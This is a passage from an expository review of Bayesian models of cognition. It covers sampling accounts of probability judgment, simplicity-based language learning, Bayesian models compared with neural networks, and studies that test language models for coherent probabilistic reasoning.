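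The Bayesian sampler and Costello and Watts's noise model differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In the noise model, people count the icy days and then the frosty ones among them, and may miscount at either step. In the Bayesian sampler, people imagine only icy days and adjust the proportion of frosty ones as usual. The difference shows in the expression P(A | B)P(B) + P(A | not-B)P(not-B) − P(A), which should equal zero. The noise model predicts an average of zero. When A and B tend to occur together, the Bayesian sampler predicts a positive value if both are rare and a negative value if both are common. For example, if 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 80% of the icy days are frosty, it predicts about 0.04.

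Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about English weather, using "icy" and "frosty" as the rare pair and "normal" and "typical" as the common one. Each person answered 40 questions three times. Four expressions of this kind for each pair gave eight tests, and seven of them differed reliably from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. When the models were compared on each person's average answers, the Bayesian sampler fit best for 40 people, the noise model for 18, and raw proportions for one.

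An experiment with 84 people used more loosely related pairs, such as "cold" and "rainy", for which the two models make nearly the same predictions. The expressions were mostly close to zero, and the Bayesian sampler was the best-fitting model for 52 of the participants.

The full spread of individual answers gave a less clear result. The Bayesian sampler did better when Zhu and colleagues allowed at most 17 samples. With larger samples, the noise model did about as well in the first experiment and better in the second. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a noise model in which people imagine only icy days would match the Bayesian sampler's averages on every question. The experiments therefore support a particular account of conditional judgments more strongly than they support the idea that a prior, rather than noise, explains people's answers.

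### Why successive samples depend on one another

The Bayesian sampler assumes that each sample is independent of the last. But drawing independent samples often requires knowing the probability of every hypothesis, which brings back the original problem. Independent sampling also doesn't match how thoughts come to mind. For example, people naming animals tend to list several pets, then several sea creatures, then several African animals.

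A family of algorithms called Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the large calculation by moving from one hypothesis to the next. The simplest version repeats three steps:

1. Make a small random change to the current hypothesis.
2. Divide the probability of the new hypothesis by that of the old one. P(d) is the same for both, so it cancels.
3. Move to the new hypothesis if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a chance equal to the ratio, so that a hypothesis half as probable wins half the time.

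Over a long run, the share of time a sampler spends on each hypothesis matches that hypothesis's posterior probability. But a short run of small steps can get stuck in one cluster of probable hypotheses and miss others far away. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2017), in *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations*, therefore used a version that runs several chains at once. Some of the chains sample from a flattened version of the probabilities, which helps them cross unlikely regions, and they can swap places with the main chain when they reach more probable hypotheses.

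They compared these methods with two features of human behaviour. The first is the size of mental jumps. The pauses between remembered items suggest that most jumps are short but a few are very long, and an exponent describes how quickly jumps become rarer as they get longer. The second is slow drift in repeated estimates, as when a person tries to reproduce a one-second interval up to 1,000 times. The drift exponent is 0 when successive answers are unrelated and 2 when each answer is the previous one plus a random change.

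| Source of the samples | Jump exponent | Drift exponent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.37 to 1.98 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Independent samples | −0.59 | −0.01 |
| One chain | 0.91 | 1.64 |
| Several linked chains | 1.27 | 1.01 |

Only the linked chains come close on both measures. Their jump exponent is a little below the human range here, but it fell within that range when the clusters were spaced differently. The match took some adjustment, with eight chains used in the jump simulation and two in the drift simulation.

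*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) combines this method with the earlier prior to model probability judgments, estimates, confidence intervals, choices, confidence in those choices and response times. Suppose 24 dots flash on a screen and a person has to say whether there were more than 25. In the model, each sample is a possible number of dots. The person keeps sampling until one answer has a fixed number more samples in its favor than the other, so harder choices take longer.

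With a margin of two and b = 1, someone who stops after two matching samples has a confidence of (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%. Someone who needs 100 samples and ends with 51 against 49 has a confidence of about 51%. People likewise feel surer of the choices they make quickly. In the simulations, wrong choices are also slower than right ones when the task is hard, as they are in people, but only if the samples depend on each other.

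If the starting point affects later samples, this could also explain why the wording of a question changes probability judgments. People give a higher probability to "baby bottles and other bottles made of glass" than to "bottles made of glass", but a lower one if the example is a shampoo bottle. A typical example may start the sampling among likely cases, and an unusual one among unlikely cases. The 2020 model cannot produce this effect.

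These models largely meet Jones and Love's demand for mechanism, because response times and drifting estimates can now be evidence against them. But the modeller still chooses the sample size, the stopping rule and the prior. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues also aimed to reproduce the general pattern in many tasks rather than fit one task closely.

Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, go further and argue that much of the variability in behaviour comes from sampling and is useful, because random moves help a search escape from a poor hypothesis. They cite an experiment that repeated identical trials and traced two-thirds of the errors in people's inferences to random variation. This supports the view that the randomness lies in the inference, but it is weaker evidence for sampling in particular. When a separate study compared models of such noise in perception, simple sampling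 on its own came third.

### The same tests on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave the same kinds of test to large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word in a text. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all long since replaced by newer models, about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. All four models broke the rules of probability in the same pattern as people, with larger errors for expressions in which plus terms outnumbered minus terms by more. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the models' answers varied most near 0.5, as people's do. The larger models were more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

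Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler as an explanation because, they argue, predicting the next word resembles Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that the noise model fits the answers equally well. A system that always answered 0.5 would also produce errors of this kind, although the language models did vary their answers.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated a 2019 study of how people combine base rates with new evidence. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both well behind the models of late 2026. The models read about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated how many doctors and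 nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji could then use the model's own estimates to calculate what its second answer should have been under Bayes' rule.

Across 420 sessions each, both models came close to the Bayesian answer, as the 294 people in the original study had. But this was a weak test of whether the models used the prior, because in at least 99% of trials they estimated that no nurses perform surgery, which would mean the person who operated must be the doctor, whatever the prior.

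The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Claude gave the figures for surgery first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%. When it gave them last, its median answer was 95%, which is inconsistent with its usual claim that no nurses perform surgery. The order affected people too, but less. In other experiments, both models criticised a person who drew the same conclusion from base rates as they had, and their criticism was stronger than people's.

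### Is an approximation rational?

In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, the philosopher Arnon Levy (2023) argues that the models cannot show this because they rely on approximations. He also rejects two possible replies, calling the mind approximately rational and changing the standard of rationality.

The weather example shows why the objection matters. Suppose the person treats her average judgments as fair prices for bets that pay £1. She will pay 33p for a bet on "cold and rainy" and 25p for one on "cold and not rainy", and she will sell a bet on "cold" for 50p. If it is cold, she wins £1 on one of the bets she bought and owes £1 on the bet she sold. If it is not cold, no bet pays. Either way she loses 8p. A standard argument for following the laws of probability is that doing so avoids such guaranteed losses.

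Someone who judges probabilities from a few mental samples would contradict herself on most occasions even if she reported the raw proportions, because different cases come to mind for each question. A prior can still make her estimates more accurate on average. If all underlying probabilities are equally common, setting b = 1 cuts the average squared error by a sixth with ten samples, and by half with two. Some individual estimates get worse. With ten samples, for example, estimates of a true probability of 0.9 become slightly less accurate. Accuracy here means closeness to what she implicitly believes, which may be wrong.

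This reply justifies a different standard, making the best use of a few samples, but does not show that people meet the Bayesian standard. Coherence may still be a useful sign of good judgment, since Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) found in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* that more coherent judgments tended to be more accurate.

People may not meet the lower standard either. Zhu and colleagues concede in the 2020 paper that using the same prior for single events and for conjunctions implies inconsistent beliefs about how likely each is. A prior that adjusts to the type of question would remove the average inconsistency and would be no harder to calculate. They speculate that people may not use one because everyday questions are often vague about whether they concern one event or two, which makes a single rule simpler and safer.

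## Learning, neural networks and language models

The Bayesian sampler's prior is a single number, which the modeller fits to people's answers. A child learning a language needs a much richer prior, which ranks every grammar that could have produced the sentences she hears. Chater proposes that such rankings come from learners' general preference for whichever hypothesis gives the shortest description of the data, an idea he developed mainly with the computer scientist Paul Vitányi.

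### Short descriptions and high priors

This is Bayes' rule in another form. An efficient code gives probable messages shorter strings of 0s and 1s than improbable ones, and the ideal length for a message of probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. A hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,024 therefore takes 10 bits to state, and one that takes 15 bits has a prior of 1/32,768. Given the hypothesis, the data take a further log₂(1/P(d | h)) bits. Adding the two lengths is equivalent to multiplying the prior by the likelihood, so the hypothesis with the shortest total length also has the highest posterior.

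In *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) imagine a language in which people only say "Hi! Bye! Hi! Bye!" One grammar generates the two words at random with equal probability, and another alternates them. Suppose the random grammar takes 10 bits to state and the alternating one takes 15. The random grammar needs another bit to encode each word, while the alternating grammar needs none, so the alternating grammar has the shorter total from the sixth word on. After 20 words the totals are 30 bits and 15 bits, giving odds of about 33,000 to one in favour of the alternating grammar. The learner has therefore rejected the random grammar even though every word she heard was consistent with it.

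English has real cases of this kind. People say "he's taller than she is" but never "he is taller than she's". A child who thinks that "is" can contract anywhere will hear nothing that contradicts her, and children seem to learn without anyone correcting their grammar. Some linguists concluded that the restriction must be innate. On the simplicity account, the restriction takes extra bits to state but saves a fraction of a bit each time it applies. Suppose the restriction takes 50 bits to state, and the looser grammar gives a contraction a probability of one quarter in places where speakers never use one. Each full "is" in such a place then takes log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42, more bits to encode under the looser grammar, so the restriction saves as many bits as it adds after about 120 of them.

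### What an ideal learner could learn from text

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, showed that this reasoning works for language in general. They assume only that some computer program, supplied with random coin tosses, could have produced the text, which they treat as a string of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of the source, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces its probabilities, μ. The ideal learner considers every possible program, gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l), and predicts the next symbol from all the programs that agree with the text so far. Over an endless text,

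total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ)

The error at each symbol is the difference between the learner's probability that the next symbol is 0 and the true probability. Ray Solomonoff proved this theorem in 1978 for any computable source.

The proof starts from the prior, which gives weight 2^(−K(μ)) to a program that reproduces the true source. The learner therefore gives any text at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability, so the learner's code for the text is at most K(μ) bits longer than the best possible code, however long the text is. At each symbol, the expected squared error is at most (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, times the expected number of extra bits used there. Adding these up over all symbols gives the bound.

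If the shortest program for a speech community's output is a million bits long, the total expected squared error is at most about 347,000. A learner whose probabilities are off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01 per symbol, and could make errors of that size on no more than about 35 million symbols, or roughly 700,000 words of English at eight symbols per character. The bound allows these errors to occur anywhere in the text, but the average error has to approach zero because the total is finite and the text is endless.

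Chater and Vitányi also proved that the probability the learner gives to ungrammatical next words adds up to a finite total, again proportional to K(μ). This answers the argument that no amount of ordinary speech could lead a learner back from an over-general rule, but it does not show that children learn this way. Nobody can build the ideal learner, because no program can compute its predictions exactly, and Chater and Vitányi point out that a child hears a limited amount of speech, some of it with mistakes. Changing the programming language also alters every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference stops mattering with enough data, but for a child the choice of language remains an inductive bias that needs explaining.

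A more practical version of the theory drops the ideal learner and compares two grammars that differ in a single rule. Hsu and Chater (2010) used large collections of English to estimate how many years of exposure would justify each of a set of restrictions, and the estimates ranged from a few months to more than a lifetime. In a follow-up with 15 constructions and 200 native speakers, people distinguished the grammatical form from the ungrammatical one more sharply when the restriction was easier to learn according to the theory (a correlation of 0.67). This result is better evidence about people than the theorem is, although the learnability estimates depend on how the researchers write each rule.

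Language models are trained to predict what comes next, the task that Chater and Vitányi analysed. The usual training penalty for each word is the logarithm of 1 over the probability that the network gave it, which is the length of the word's code. Training therefore shortens the description of the text, but it does not normally count the length of the network's own description, which Chater's sum also includes. Chater and Vitányi's theorem does not show that adjusting a network's weights will find a good solution.

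Even so, the success of these models supports one of Chater's conclusions. In 2013, Hsu and colleagues described the language systems of the day as "still very far from being able to acquire language from mere exposure", but added that the pace of progress suggested there might be no barrier in principle. Networks with no built-in grammar now write fluent English after training on text, though they have needed far more language than a child hears. Tenenbaum (2026) points out in *Language Is Not All You Need* that even GPT-2, a small early model, trained on more than a human lifetime's worth of language. These networks therefore show that the information is in the text, but they are weaker evidence of how a child extracts it from a few years of conversation.

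### The 2010 dispute

Chater doubted that neural networks would be the best starting point for a theory of the mind. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights, and learns by adjusting these weights to reduce its errors. In 2010, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues argued that researchers should begin with explicit hypotheses, such as trees, grammars and causal diagrams. McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues replied in the same journal issue, in *Letting structure emerge*, that such structures are "occasionally useful but often misleading" descriptions of what many simple processes produce together.

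The case for explicit structure relied on experiments in which people learned, for example, that horses, cows and dolphins share some property, then judged whether all mammals have it. A model that arranged species in a family tree matched their judgments better than one that placed species in a two-dimensional space. The spatial model did better when people judged whether a type of artifact found near three American cities would be found near all major American cities. A modeller can swap one structure for another to see which assumption matters, which is hard to do with a neural network's weights.

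McClelland and colleagues objected that the real world does not fit such structures neatly. For example, predatory birds, fish and mammals resemble one another in ways that a family tree leaves out. McClelland and colleagues preferred a network that Timothy Rogers and James McClelland had trained on simple facts, such as that a canary can fly. The network learned to separate plants from animals first, and then one kind of animal from another, without anyone supplying a tree. When dogs were common in its training, it called a goat a dog for a while, as a young child might.

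They also doubted that a theorist can identify the problem before studying the mechanism. If an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place and then hides it in another, infants of 8 to 10 months tend to reach for the first place. Piaget thought they did not yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. But infants make the same error when there is no toy, and a change of posture can remove it, which suggests that the error comes from how they plan a reach. A Bayesian model of the infant's beliefs about objects would then address the wrong problem. Griffiths and colleagues answered that any theory can start from a wrong assumption, and that an explicit assumption is easier to correct. They added that the networks were themselves crude simplifications of the brain.

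Later developments have weakened some of Griffiths and colleagues' other arguments. They said that a child told that dolphins are mammals can rearrange her categories at once, while a network cannot easily reorganise itself in response to a sentence. McClelland and colleagues thought that people memorise such facts quickly but take years to reorganise what they know. Language models can now use a fact from a prompt immediately, with no change to their weights, so the limitation does not apply to networks in general. Griffiths and colleagues also said that, of the approaches psychologists had considered, structured statistical models came closest to human performance in language, vision and reasoning. Large networks now perform better than those models, but this does not show that people learn as networks do, and researchers still disagree about how quickly children reorganise what they know.

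Others saw no need to choose between Bayesian models and neural networks. Huber and Cowell (2010), in *Theory-driven modeling or model-driven theorizing?*, argued that a theory should come before the choice of model. Huber's theory was that the mind discounts objects it has just seen, to avoid confusing them with new ones. He and his colleagues had built it first as a Bayesian model and later as a network whose connections weaken with use. John Kruschke, in another letter, agreed that both approaches were needed but warned that a Bayesian model loses its appeal if it fits behaviour only because it approximates Bayes' rule badly. This is a fair challenge to the sampling models, whose explanations depend heavily on the samples being small.

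### Bayes as the problem, networks as the solution

*Bayesian models and neural networks*, the twelfth chapter of the 2024 textbook, treats the two approaches as compatible answers at different levels of analysis. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant wrote the chapter without Chater. In their account, Bayes' rule describes the problem and its ideal solution, and a neural network may carry out that solution.

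In the simplest case, the two are identical. Suppose a filter decides whether an email is spam by checking for the word "prize" and the recipient's name. One email in five is spam.

| Clue | Probability if spam | Probability if not spam |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "prize" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Contains the recipient's name | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A "naive" Bayesian model assumes that the clues are independent within each class. For an email that contains "prize" but no name, it multiplies 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 to get 0.08 for spam, and 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.4 to get 0.016 for not spam. The posterior for spam is 0.08/0.096, or about 0.83.

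A one-layer network starts from a fixed number, adds a weight for each clue that is present, and applies the function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) to the total, t. Each weight is the log of the likelihood ratio when the clue is present minus the log of the ratio when it is absent, which gives 2.94 for "prize" and −1.79 for the name. The starting number, −1.33, combines the prior with the ratios for two absent clues. The total for this email is 1.61, which the function converts to 0.83. With these weights, the network gives the Bayesian answer for every email, although none of its steps looks like Bayes' rule. A network that learns its own weights may learn different ones, especially if the clues are not independent.

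Training methods can also contain priors. Engineers often shrink all the weights slightly at each training step to stop them from growing too large. The chapter shows that this "weight decay" has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for each weight. Training then searches for the single set of weights with the highest posterior probability, without tracking the uncertainty about them.

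Networks can also learn to approximate Bayesian inference from examples. In 2020 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues trained a very small network to produce posteriors, and it did better on the kinds of problem that were common in its training than on unfamiliar ones. People likewise reason better with probabilities they find believable. This suggests that the brain reuses past inferences rather than applying a general-purpose method that works equally well on any numbers.

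A preference for small weights is still a long way from a preference for certain kinds of grammar. Thomas McCoy and Griffiths, in work published in 2025, found a way to give a network a prior of that richer kind. They call it prior distillation:

1. Write the prior as a program that generates artificial languages, each of which is a set of strings. One language might contain c, cc, ccc and so on.
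2. Draw many languages from the prior and generate strings from each.
3. Train a network briefly on some strings from one language, and measure its errors on other strings from that language.
4. Adjust the weights that the network started with so that the same brief training would have produced fewer errors, then repeat with another language.

After many rounds, the network starts from weights that let it quickly learn the languages the prior favours. It needed about as much data to learn new artificial languages as a Bayesian model with explicit grammars did. Its starting weights favoured recursion, in which a pattern can contain another pattern of the same kind. The network could also learn aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences.

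Both sides of the 2010 dispute can find some support in this result. The trained network contains no explicit grammar, as McClelland and colleagues would want, but its bias came from a grammar that the researchers wrote first. Distillation does not explain how a child would come to have such a bias.

### Do language models reason as Bayes' rule requires?

If a language model behaves as though it had a prior over strings of text, it should produce common strings more accurately than rare ones, even when the task has only one right answer. McCoy and colleagues tested this prediction in 2023. GPT-4 counted letters correctly more often when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, and 30 is more than four times as common in ordinary text. It also did better at reversing lists and decoding simple ciphers when the correct output was a likely sentence. A prior should make no difference when the evidence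 determines the answer, so this effect is a failure of inference as well as a sign of what the network learned.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. It scored much higher overall than GPT-4, and the probability of the answer affected it less, though it still did better when the answer was a probable string. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the o1 result is also dated.

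Language models' judgments about single events are often incoherent, as people's are. The models can also be poor at updating their judgments as evidence arrives. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to a user over several rounds. The models had to infer the user's preferences from her choices, such as whether she cared more about price or the number of stops. Most improved little after the first round, whereas a Bayesian model kept improving. Qiu and colleagues then trained language models to imitate the Bayesian model's guesses, including its early mistakes. This worked better than training them on the right answers, and the improvement carried over to recommending hotels and products. The models could evidently learn to update their beliefs well, but ordinary training on text had not been enough.

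### Probabilistic programs and the frame problem

Tenenbaum, who wrote the 2024 textbook with Griffiths and Chater, draws a stronger conclusion than the one in the chapter on networks. He thinks rational thought comes before language, in infants and animals, and that language then extends it. He therefore thinks an artificial mind should reason with probabilistic programs and use a language model mainly to translate words into those programs.

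In one experiment, his group gave people descriptions of a table with stacks of red and yellow blocks and asked whether more red or yellow blocks would fall if somebody bumped it. A language model turned each description into code for a rough physical simulation. The average of a few simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier model had predicted the answers of people who looked at pictures. A later system writes a small program for each new situation. Given the results of a series of canoe races, it infers how strong each athlete is. If it is then given the information that one athlete had a stomach virus, it estimates the effect, adds it to the program, and recalculates. Its judgments were closer to people's than those of a language model alone.

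One objection to this approach is that large networks may have made the separate reasoning engine unnecessary. Tenenbaum replies that their abilities are uneven. He cites GPT-5.2, which scored 100% on a hard competition for high-school students in December 2025 but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Newer models are much stronger, so such failures are weak evidence of a lasting limit. His own systems also depend on language models to recall relevant facts and write the programs. He acknowledges that the results are preliminary and that people wrote part of the code. Scaled networks are well ahead as engineering, but his argument is stronger as psychology, where a model has to match people's judgments, including their mistakes, and learn from as little data as they do.

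In their early work, Oaksford and Chater left the mental steps out of their model of "if" sentences because of the frame problem, which artificial intelligence researchers had still not solved by 2009, after 40 years of work. Language models can now handle many everyday cases of the problem. If told that the library is closed, they can infer that a student will not be studying there, even if nobody has listed closed libraries as an exception.

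This weakens the objection from Stenning and van Lambalgen that a Bayesian reasoner would have to store a probability for every possible exception in advance. In Tenenbaum's system, an exception enters the model only when somebody mentions it. But Bayes' rule plays no part in adding it, because the rule only redistributes belief among existing hypotheses. The language model generates the addition, and researchers can't tell how from its weights. To turn this into a theory of human reasoning, they would have to show that the language model produces the same exceptions that occur to people and omits the same ones that people miss.
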